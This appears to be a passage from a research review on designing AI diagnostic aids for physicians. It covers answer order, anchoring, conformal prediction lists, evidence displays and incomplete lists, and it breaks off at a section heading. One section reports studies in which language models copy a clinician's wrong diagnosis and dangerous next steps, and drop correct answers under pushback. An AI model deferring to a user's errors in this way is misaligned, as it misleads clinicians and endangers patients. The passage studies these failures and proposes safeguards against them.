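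The Canadian participants also received the rest of the case regardless of what they had been thinking, so an early list could not lead them to ask a better question. That is the main benefit that supporters of early lists expect.

### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model and could use its analysis from the start. The other 43 answered on their own with their usual references, then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then kept or revised those answers. The model could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's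 and gave evidence for and against each.

Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. Scores were significantly higher with either order than with conventional resources, but the difference between the two orders was not significant (3 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

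The AI-first group did 8.9% better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect the patient. This result is less secure than it looks because it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers used a simple test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed several. The groups also differed in more than order, since the comparison table was optional for the AI-first group but was supposed to appear automatically for the other group. The model left it out in 10% of the latter group's cases.

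The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who got a second opinion, not from a separate group, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit of looking again. As in McDuff's and Bentegeac's trials, they may have held back on their first answers. But the unaided doctors in Goh's trial scored about the same on these cases, so any such effect was probably small.

After these physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). The drops are visible only because the physicians had answered first. The AI-first group may have had more or fewer drops, but the trial cannot show which.

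### How far people anchor on the AI

Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's answer persuades physicians more when they see it before finishing their own assessment, and they cite a radiology study that found such an effect. More general experiments on anchoring support this. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people made numerical estimates and saw an irrelevant or misleading number, the anchor, either before or after the information they needed. The researchers divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower ratio means stronger anchoring. The ratio averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

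A person who answers first can still be swayed by the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 in their final answer and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their answer better or worse.

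These were numbers, however, and people can easily settle on a number between their own and the AI's. A doctor deciding between a heart attack and a torn aorta has to keep her diagnosis or change it, and she may find it easier to keep it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews evidence that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment and more readily accept advice that fits what they already believe. It also cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it. If discounting is the usual reaction, it is a serious problem for a tool meant to widen hypotheses, because the tool's most useful suggestions are the ones the doctor hadn't considered.

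Doctors often prefer to answer first. GP trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically described working out their own diagnoses and then using a language model to check or challenge them. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The pathologists' results are a reason to be careful with such statements, since people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

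Anchoring on an AI that answers first may also be weaker in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ detectably either. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the results would look the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, in which case it would not have widened their hypotheses.

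### When the model repeats the physician

A language model can also anchor on a person's answer. If a physician answers first and then shows the model her answer, the model may repeat it. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's assessment, but its input included that assessment, and the transcripts suggested that the instruction had failed.

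To check, they randomly chose 29 encounters from each group, all involving the same two cases. They took the three diagnoses that physicians gave before seeing the AI and used GPT-4o to judge whether each one, or an equivalent, appeared in the model's analysis. All three appeared in 48% of the analyses written after the model saw the physician's answer, and in 3% of those written from the case alone.

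The 3% is therefore an estimate of how often the model and a physician would agree completely by coincidence. It doesn't mean that physicians who saw the AI's analysis first then disagreed with it. The sample is small and covers only two cases, but the gap, about 14 analyses against 1, is too wide to explain by chance.

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice face a similar problem. Physicians who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a question assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the model discussed that disease without first asking about other symptoms.

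Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, running eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases. Each model wrote a list of diagnoses from the case alone, and another after seeing a clinician's list and proposed next steps, with instructions not to mimic the clinician. The share of runs in which the model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% before the model saw the clinician's input to 93.5% after. With GPT-4o and the real physicians' answers from Everett's trial, the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

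Whether this helps depends on the clinician. When her list included the right diagnosis, the models included it more often than they had alone, by an average of 20 percentage points. Some of that gain is copying. When the researchers removed the right diagnosis from her list and replaced her next steps with poor ones, the models included the right diagnosis 5 points less often than they had alone. GPT-4o lost 30 points, GPT-5 lost 10 with reasoning switched off and between 2 and 4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

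The average loss of 5 points matters because it affects patients whose doctor has missed the diagnosis, and they are the ones the tool is for. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps that reviewers thought could cause a death, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. All the models tested have since been superseded, but a buyer can run the same test on a current one by giving it a case twice, once alone and once with a plausible list that omits the right answer.

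Agreement is also less informative when the model repeats the physician's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician's leading diagnosis is right in 60% of cases and the model's in 70%, that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they name the same wrong disease a quarter of the time. They then agree in 45% of cases, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. If the model instead copies the physician in half of all cases, they agree far more often but are right only 70% of the time when they agree. The physician cannot tell which agreements are copies. In Everett's trial, 97% of the second-opinion physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists.

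Models that are less easily talked out of a right answer also tend to be harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues had simulated clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it corrected a wrong one only 26% to 28% of the time. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise physicians to get a list of diagnoses from a model that switches easily before sharing their own thinking, and to treat a model that rarely switches as a separate second opinion instead of debating it.

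Giving a model human answers can make it more accurate. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which the pooled input of several physicians improved models' diagnoses of complex cases. However, a doctor who consults a tool alone can give it only one opinion, which is misleading if she has missed the diagnosis.

### Keeping the two answers apart

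Expressing doubt is an easy way to reduce repetition. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had missed because of the misleading list, and they still benefited from good input. The statement did less to stop them from repeating the most dangerous next steps. Software that adds it on a physician's behalf could also misrepresent her if she is confident in her reasoning.

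A more dependable remedy is to withhold the physician's answer until the model has written its own. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an online demonstration that cites Everett's trial, does this with two separate requests to the model. The physician and the model each list their diagnoses before receiving the other's. The software then combines the lists and marks who suggested each diagnosis. The site reports no test of whether physicians do better with it.

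Other research has tested parts of this arrangement. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, each model wrote a list of diagnoses from the case alone, as it would in a separate request that left out the physician's input. Separate requests therefore prevent a misleading physician from making the model's list worse. They also lose the 20-point gain from a well-informed physician, but this matters little when the two lists are combined, because the correct diagnosis is already on the physician's list.

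Bentegeac's trial with kidney specialists comes closest to testing the whole arrangement, because participants answered first and then saw an analysis that didn't depend on their answers. Its results suggest that a late, independent suggestion can help, even though participants often didn't adopt correct ones. But no group saw GPT-5's answer first, so the trial can't show whether an early suggestion would have worked better.

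Lopez and colleagues warn that even when the model and the physician answer independently, the risk of anchoring returns once their answers are combined. If a language model writes the combined version, it may drop its own suggestions in favour of the physician's without indicating it. A designer can prevent this by having ordinary software display both original lists side by side and using the model only to comment on them.

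### Early help or an independent answer

An early list can improve a doctor's questions as well as her conclusions, and she sees it before she has a diagnosis to defend. But she can then no longer form a view that the list hasn't influenced, and an auditor has no record of one.

Answering first preserves that record, but many of the junior doctors who tried Isabel found it cumbersome. Answering first also delays the tool's best suggestions until the doctor is most likely to dismiss them.

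The trials don't settle which of these drawbacks is greater. The English GPs did somewhat better with an early list, the Canadian participants did better with a late one, and Everett's physicians did about equally well overall with either. The answer may depend on whether the clinician can still gather information. A GP at the start of a consultation can use an early list to decide what to ask. A specialist reviewing a finished set of test results can't use the list that way, so she loses less by writing down her own answer before she looks at the AI's.

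The two orders can also be combined. Sibbald's early group wrote down some quick guesses, saw Isabel's list, and then read the rest of the case. This gives doctors early help and still records what they thought of unprompted. But those guesses included the right diagnosis only 12% of the time, so they are a poor guide to what the doctors would have concluded without the tool.

An organisation that wants early lists could instead delay them in a random sample of cases until the doctor has committed to an answer. Doctors would still see a list for every patient. The sample would show what doctors conclude on their own and how they respond to late advice, and comparing it with the remaining cases would show which order works better for them.

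## Deciding how many candidates to show, in what order and with what evidence

Whether a list of diagnoses comes early or late, making it longer improves coverage but makes it harder to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's first three entries include the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, its first five in 80% and its first ten in 88%. When the right diagnosis is there, a doctor picks it 80% of the time from three entries, 72% from five and 60% from ten. If she always picks from the list, she is correct in 56%, 58% and 53% of all cases, so five entries suit her best.

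A longer list is less of a problem if the clinician can still order tests before choosing. The best length also depends on the patient. One entry may be enough for typical symptoms of a bladder infection, but an unexplained headache may need more than ten.

### A list that changes length with the case

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives longer lists of possible diagnoses when a model is uncertain and shorter ones when it is confident. It needs a model that assigns a probability or other score to every diagnosis in a predefined set, and past cases for which the right diagnosis is known.

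The designer first chooses an error rate, α, such as 0.1. For each of $n$ past cases, she looks up the probability the model gave to the diagnosis that turned out to be right and subtracts it from 1. The result is high when the truth would have surprised the model. She sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score, $\hat{q}$, is the cut-off. For a new patient $x$, the tool lists every diagnosis $y$ that scores no higher:

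$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q} \,\}.$$

With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the tool lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient with chest pain a 55% chance of a heart attack, 20% of a dissection, 17% of a lung clot and 8% for all other conditions combined, the list has three entries. If it gives another patient a 92% chance of a heart attack, the list has one.

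This works because, if the new patient resembles the past ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing among the lowest 90, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list. In general, the list contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces a cut-off near 1 and therefore very long lists.

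With α = 0.1, up to one list in ten omits the right diagnosis, and the doctor cannot tell from a list whether it is one of them. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from those used to calibrate the tool, as when a clinic calibrates it on emergency patients and then uses it in general practice.

Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across all patients. If 2% of people with chest pain have a dissection, a tool could leave dissection off all their lists and still meet its 90% target. *Conformal prediction* has this weakness wherever a few answers are common and many are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies it using photographs of plant and animal species. The researchers simulated an expert who always recognises the right species if it is on the list, so her accuracy on a species is the share of its photographs whose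 lists include it. When they adjusted the scores for how common each species was, her accuracy rose on the species she had done worst on and fell only slightly on those she had done best on.

### Experiments with variable lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists help people. 450 people, recruited online, did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers tuned the conformal sets to contain the right answer about as often as the fixed lists did.

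| Task | Average length of conformal set | Set contained the right answer | Top 3 contained the right answer | Advantage of sets over top 3 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.7 |

People were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks. On emotions, for example, they scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. The sets were shorter, and their length also indicated the model's uncertainty. The main experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed, but length clearly matters, because accuracy fell to 56.9% when the researchers lengthened the emotion sets slightly, to an average of 2.77 entries.

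The sets helped most when they had only one entry, which made them recommendations. The experiment is therefore good evidence for short lists when people must pick an answer, but little evidence about whether a list makes people consider more hypotheses. On emotions and names, people would have done better by copying the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time on emotions. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people with the sets tended to do worse than people without help.

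Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, and participants chose from the sets at close to that rate (95% of the time on objects, where the stated figure was 94%). People could match the overall rate without going outside the sets on the right occasions, so the match doesn't show that their trust was well judged.

#### Forcing people to choose from the list

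Some researchers go further and require people to choose from the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people make 194,407 judgments about images. A strict version of the system required people to choose from the list, while a lenient version encouraged them to do so but allowed other answers. People were more accurate with the strict version, so answering from outside the list lowered their accuracy on average.

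The same study searches for the best α. Raising α makes the sets shorter and easier to use, but they omit the right answer more often. Testing every value on enough people would take a long time, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that someone who finds the right answer in a set of five would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it. This speeds up the search because one response can help evaluate many values of α. Their data supported a version of this assumption about average success. A hospital could likewise choose the list length at which its own doctors do best, instead of taking 90% coverage from a textbook.

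The underlying data are unusually good for studying set size. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), 16 different people judged each image, and each saw a set of a different size, from one label to all 16. That paper reuses the data to examine when a system should show a set at all.

Under the strict rule, a person who would have been right alone must be wrong if the set omits the correct answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. The designer can cap how often it happens, but experiments with real human answers showed a trade-off between reducing harm and increasing accuracy.

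In diagnosis, the rule would stop a doctor from recording a torn aorta that she had thought of and the AI had not. The rule makes some sense for sorting images into 16 known categories, but much less when the list of options is incomplete and the doctor has examined the patient. It also defeats the purpose of a tool meant to add to what she considers.

A lenient list creates a different problem, because she has to decide how to use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set is not fully defined. A doctor who knows that the chance of a dissection is 5% can weigh that against the risks and cost of a scan. But if she knows only that dissection is on a list that contains the correct diagnosis nine times out of ten, the chance could be 5% or 40%. A set does show that several answers fit the evidence, which a single answer with a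 confidence figure may not. Showing rough probabilities beside the entries would give her both kinds of information, but it would also point her towards a favourite.

### What a high rate of agreement means

Most real products rank their lists, and the largest study of one comes from K Health, an American company that runs an online primary care practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) analysed 102,059 visits. Before each visit, an automated chat asked the patient roughly 25 questions. The clinician then saw a summary and up to five possible diagnoses, most likely first, before talking to the patient by text or video. The median list had two entries.

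Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top entry in 60.9%. *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (Kueper, 2023) reports that they chose a lower entry in 23.3% of visits and a diagnosis that wasn't on the list in 15.8%.

These figures measure how often the clinicians and the AI agreed, which doesn't show how much the AI influenced the clinicians. A fifth of the visits were for bladder infections, and in those the clinician's diagnosis was on the list 98.9% of the time, but nearly any clinician would recognise a typical bladder infection without a list. An agreement rate of 84.2% could come from clinicians who never looked at the AI's suggestions, from clinicians who took one whenever it seemed passable, or from a mixture of the two. The researchers couldn't tell these apart because they had no group of visits in which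 the clinician didn't see the list.

The figures don't measure accuracy either, because the clinician's own diagnosis was treated as the right answer. For this reason, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) call the 84.2% "concordance" in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. Calibrating a conformal list on such records would also be a mistake, because the method would then guarantee that the list contained what clinicians usually conclude after seeing the AI's suggestions, which may not be what the patient has.

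To test for this problem, Zeltzer and colleagues asked three other clinicians to diagnose 220 of the cases without seeing the AI's list or the original diagnosis. On average, they chose something on the list 85.7% of the time, about as often as the clinicians who had seen it. They chose the top entry about 58% of the time, also close to the original clinicians' rate. The researchers, most of whom K Health had paid, concluded that clinicians did not rely too heavily on the AI.

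This is useful evidence against wholesale copying, but the reviewers read only the automated interview, while the original clinicians also talked to the patient and could learn things that pointed away from the list. Without the list, the clinicians might have agreed with the AI less often than the reviewers did. The chat also chose its interview questions using early guesses about the diagnosis, so those guesses influenced the evidence even for reviewers who never saw the AI's suggestions.

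The averages are also a poor guide to the cases in which a doctor most needs new hypotheses. Agreement fell to 32.9% for asthma and 42.4% for dermatitis. Kueper looked at 71 less common diagnoses, which made up more than a quarter of the visits, and found that the AI never suggested 12 of them. The study also left out visits that ended with a vague diagnosis or more than one, and these may well have been the hardest.

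A later study from the same group has the same limitation. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared an AI's advice in urgent care visits with the physicians' final recommendations, but the physicians "may or may not have viewed" the advice. Anyone running such a service could learn far more by hiding or reordering the list in a random sample of visits.

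### Random order and a place for dangerous conditions

When clinicians in the K Health study chose from the list, they chose the top entry 72% of the time. The AI may rank well, or people may favour whatever comes first. The reviewers, who saw no ranking, picked the AI's top entry nearly as often, so position probably had only a modest effect there. Shuffling the entries would settle this by showing whether clinicians choose the same diagnosis more often when it appears first than when it appears second.

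Kostopoulou's GPs saw their list in random order, and Cresswell and colleagues also withheld the model's ranking, as well as its probabilities. Their participants still benefited, so a list can be useful without showing which candidate the model ranks highest. But when the ranking is good, a random order discards useful information, and this matters more for longer lists. Doctors may also read the order as a ranking, as the Canadian emergency physicians did with Isabel's list. A tool that shuffles its entries, or groups them by body system as early versions of Isabel did, should label the order clearly.

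More seriously, ranking by probability ignores how harmful it would be to miss each diagnosis. Suppose missing a dissection is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a dissection is above about 2%. At 3%, dissection would justify a scan, but it would be near the bottom of a ranked list, and a cut-off of 15% would remove it.

One solution is to give dangerous conditions their own group with a lower cut-off. The Iowa checklist cards marked such conditions, although that trial didn't test the marks separately. A designer can also calibrate the group separately. If she runs the conformal method only on past patients who had a dissection, with α = 0.05, the tool should flag at least 95% of future dissections that resemble them. She needs at least 19 such patients, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the ranking.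 This minimum is a practical obstacle for rare diseases, and even with 19 patients, the cut-off could be so loose that the tool flags dissection in almost everyone.

Doctors will soon learn to skip the group if it flags too many conditions, such as the same five emergencies for every patient with chest pain. They are more likely to keep reading it if each entry includes the finding that put it there and the quickest way to rule it out. For an aortic dissection, the finding might be a difference in blood pressure between the two arms.

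### Showing evidence instead of an answer

Giving a reason for each entry brings the tool partway to the hypothesis-driven support that Miller proposed in 2023. Miller objects to one-sided explanations as part of a broader argument that the person should control which hypotheses to explore, and when.

Miller also argues that because people already form and test hypotheses, a tool should help them as they do so. If an AI instead recommends an answer and explains it, the person has the extra task of judging whether the AI's reasoning is sound.

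He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists as a reason not to keep an open mind for its own sake. The best trainees jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who stayed open to everything did not do much better. If this holds more widely, a doctor needs to see which findings her favourite diagnosis fails to explain, as well as a list of alternatives.

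When Miller described the two imaginary friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, who gives his opinion, to Prudence, who gives evidence. This is weak support for Prudence's approach, because people may like the idea of it more than the work of weighing the evidence. Miller also discusses experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think before seeing it, but they liked those designs least.

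#### How to weigh a piece of evidence

A tool that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis needs a way to measure it. The *weight of evidence* that a finding $e$ gives to a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

The fraction compares how likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with zero weight makes no difference. Adding the weight to the log odds of the hypothesis before the finding gives the log odds after it.

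Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that her patient has a dissection, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns of a finding that is four times as likely with a dissection as without one. The odds become 4 to 9, and the chance rises to about 31%. If a second finding is half as likely with a dissection as without one, the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%. On a screen, the first finding would appear as a bar in favour and the second as a shorter bar against.

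A tool can add weights like this only if the findings are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. Otherwise it counts the same evidence twice, as INTERNIST-1 did with bilirubin in the blood and the urine.

A second difficulty is that "not $h$" covers only the alternatives the system knows about. For example, a finding might occur in 40% of heart attacks, 10% of lung clots and 90% of dissections. If the system knows only the first two diseases, the finding is four times as likely with a heart attack as without one, and counts strongly in favour of it. If the system also knows about dissections and considers them as likely as clots, the finding occurs in 50% of the alternatives and counts slightly against a heart attack. The evidence shown for one diagnosis can therefore be badly wrong when another is missing, without looking odd to the doctor.

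#### The first direct test

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 members of the public to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, and to say how likely each answer was. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against all three answers, but no recommendation. The researchers picked the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

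| Measure | Answer with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance when the AI was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. It was slightly but significantly better for the group that saw evidence for all three answers. The same group went along with the AI's mistakes far less often than people who saw a recommendation, and rejected its correct answers somewhat more often. Showing only the evidence for an answer and hiding the answer itself worked badly, because people often couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support.

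Whether people do better with evidence for all three answers or with a recommendation depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, the evidence reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7, so people do better with the evidence when the AI is wrong half the time. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would do better with the recommendation once the AI was right in more than about 76% of cases. Many diagnostic tools are more accurate than that on common conditions and less accurate on unusual ones, which suggests saving the more demanding format for unusual conditions, if the tool can recognise them.

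A second experiment, in which 95 people explained their choices in writing, showed that participants with evidence for all three answers used it more than the other groups did. They also noticed when two answers had similar support. But for one house, the right answer was a high price, while all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw the evidence chose medium, even though the screen showed no recommendation.

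### Comparisons with other formats

The house-price study had only three possible answers, and its participants were not doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting AI output to 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

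| Format | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first entry, 80% for all five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

These results seem to count against showing a list. The list barely helped, and radiologists who saw it were the most likely to repeat GPT-4's errors. A single recommendation with reasons, which is what Bluster offers, worked best. (The ranges in the last column are for errors with a sound explanation and errors with a faulty one.)

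However, GPT-4 gave different answers in each format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list and in four when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but the list's extra errors may have come in cases where the wrong answer was especially tempting. When they looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. GPT-4 must have been right in most of these cases for the scores with AI to be so high, so they don't show how the formats compare when it is wrong.

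Asking a model for a list can change the answer it puts first, and in this study it made that answer worse. A builder could have the model reason through the case before writing the list, then check that the top entry is as accurate as the answer the model gives when asked for only one. Newer models that reason before they answer may not have this weakness.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied evidence shown next to an AI's verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open each of the two documents the AI had used with one click. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

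They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so they could often tell the difference. Adding a written explanation, whether of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, had no detectable effect on this, but it made people less likely to open all the documents (55% and 57% in the two groups with an explanation, compared with 83% without one). A fluent summary can evidently lead people to read less of the evidence.

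Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't show how much worse people would have done without them. It does show that where the documents are placed matters. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% did so, whereas here 64% opened both documents for every claim. In pilot sessions that asked only whether the claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. The researchers changed the task because they wanted to study the AI's verdicts, but a designer who wants people to judge for themselves might prefer the original task.

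*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for investigating alerts about possible network intrusions, which also presents evidence without recommending an answer. It suggests which information to look at, such as packet counts or the contents of a message, and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. In a trial with 13 people who weren't security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. The trial tested the whole assistant, including its advice on where to look, so the gains can't be attributed to the evidence format. Still, suggesting which information to check is a promising way to widen people's view without naming an answer.

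In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 physicians think aloud as they planned treatment for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians saw different combinations of eight kinds of AI information, including features that made the patient unusual, risk estimates, what clinicians had done for similar patients, and treatment recommendations. Different kinds prompted different thinking, such as resolving a contradiction in the data, considering an alternative or settling on a plan. The study didn't measure whether decisions improved, and it concerned treatment, so it can't show which kinds work best for diagnosis. But it suggests that designers can choose information to suit the thinking doctors need to do. If doctors settle on a diagnosis too soon, showing them an unusual feature that it doesn't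 explain may help more than adding another candidate diagnosis.

### The cost in effort and the power of selection

Miller expects his approach to require extra work, but it didn't take people longer in the house-price experiment, which involved only six facts and three answers. A doctor comparing six facts against 20 diagnoses would face 120 pieces of evidence. A busy emergency physician won't read them all, and Miller would keep recommendations for hurried decisions.

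A designer can reduce the doctor's effort by showing the names of the diagnoses first and the evidence only on request, or by showing only the findings that separate the leading candidates. But leaving evidence out gives the tool more influence over the doctor's judgment. If it shows five findings that fit a heart attack and one that fits a dissection, it is effectively recommending a diagnosis of heart attack. Even when every finding is shown, a doctor can add up the evidence bars and see which diagnosis the system rates most likely.

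Withholding the AI's answer doesn't protect people when its evidence is wrong. The clearest example is the house that misled everyone, where participants had no recommendation and still followed the AI into an error. People need something to check the evidence against, such as the patient's own words or the scan itself. In the house-price experiment, some people disagreed with the AI because they thought it had overlooked the age of the house, which they could see for themselves.

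A fairer display would choose the evidence for every candidate by the same rule, such as showing the three strongest findings for it and the three strongest against it. It would also show which of the patient's findings the system had not used, and let the doctor add her own diagnosis, which it would treat the same way. An auditor could measure how much the display still steers doctors by giving comparable groups of them the same cases with different selections of true findings. If changing the selection shifts their diagnoses as much as a recommendation would, the tool is in effect recommending a diagnosis.

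## Preparing for lists that leave out the right answer

A fair display treats every listed diagnosis alike, but it doesn't help when the right diagnosis isn't on the list. The older diagnosis generators left out the right answer in about 30% of cases, and AMIE's ten suggestions left it out in about 41% of the published puzzles.

A list that leaves out the right answer may be worse than no list. A doctor without a list has to ask what could explain the patient's findings, whereas a list lets her ask the easier question of which listed diagnosis fits best. One of them always will, even if they all fit badly. Suppose a patient with chest pain has an aortic dissection, but the list names only a heart attack, a lung clot and an inflamed heart lining. The doctor may compare the three carefully, settle on the heart attack and never think of the aorta, which is premature closure even though she considered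 several hypotheses.

### Why people overlook the gap

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. People also thought a branch was more important when the researchers split it in two. A list that names two kinds of pneumonia may therefore make pneumonia seem more likely than a list that names it once.

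Doctors have a similar weakness. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and asked for probabilities. The physicians tended to discount possibilities that the question didn't name. This fits *support theory*, which holds that an event seems more likely when its description lists the specific ways it could happen. For example, "some other disease" can seem less likely than "a dissection or a collapsed lung", even though it includes both.

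Spitzer and colleagues suggest that something like this happened to their radiologists, who often repeated GPT-4's errors when they saw a list of five diagnoses. The radiologists may have assumed the five options were complete and looked no further. But in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, so a missing answer can't explain those errors. The study also didn't record which diagnoses the radiologists considered.

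### A trial in which half the lists were incomplete

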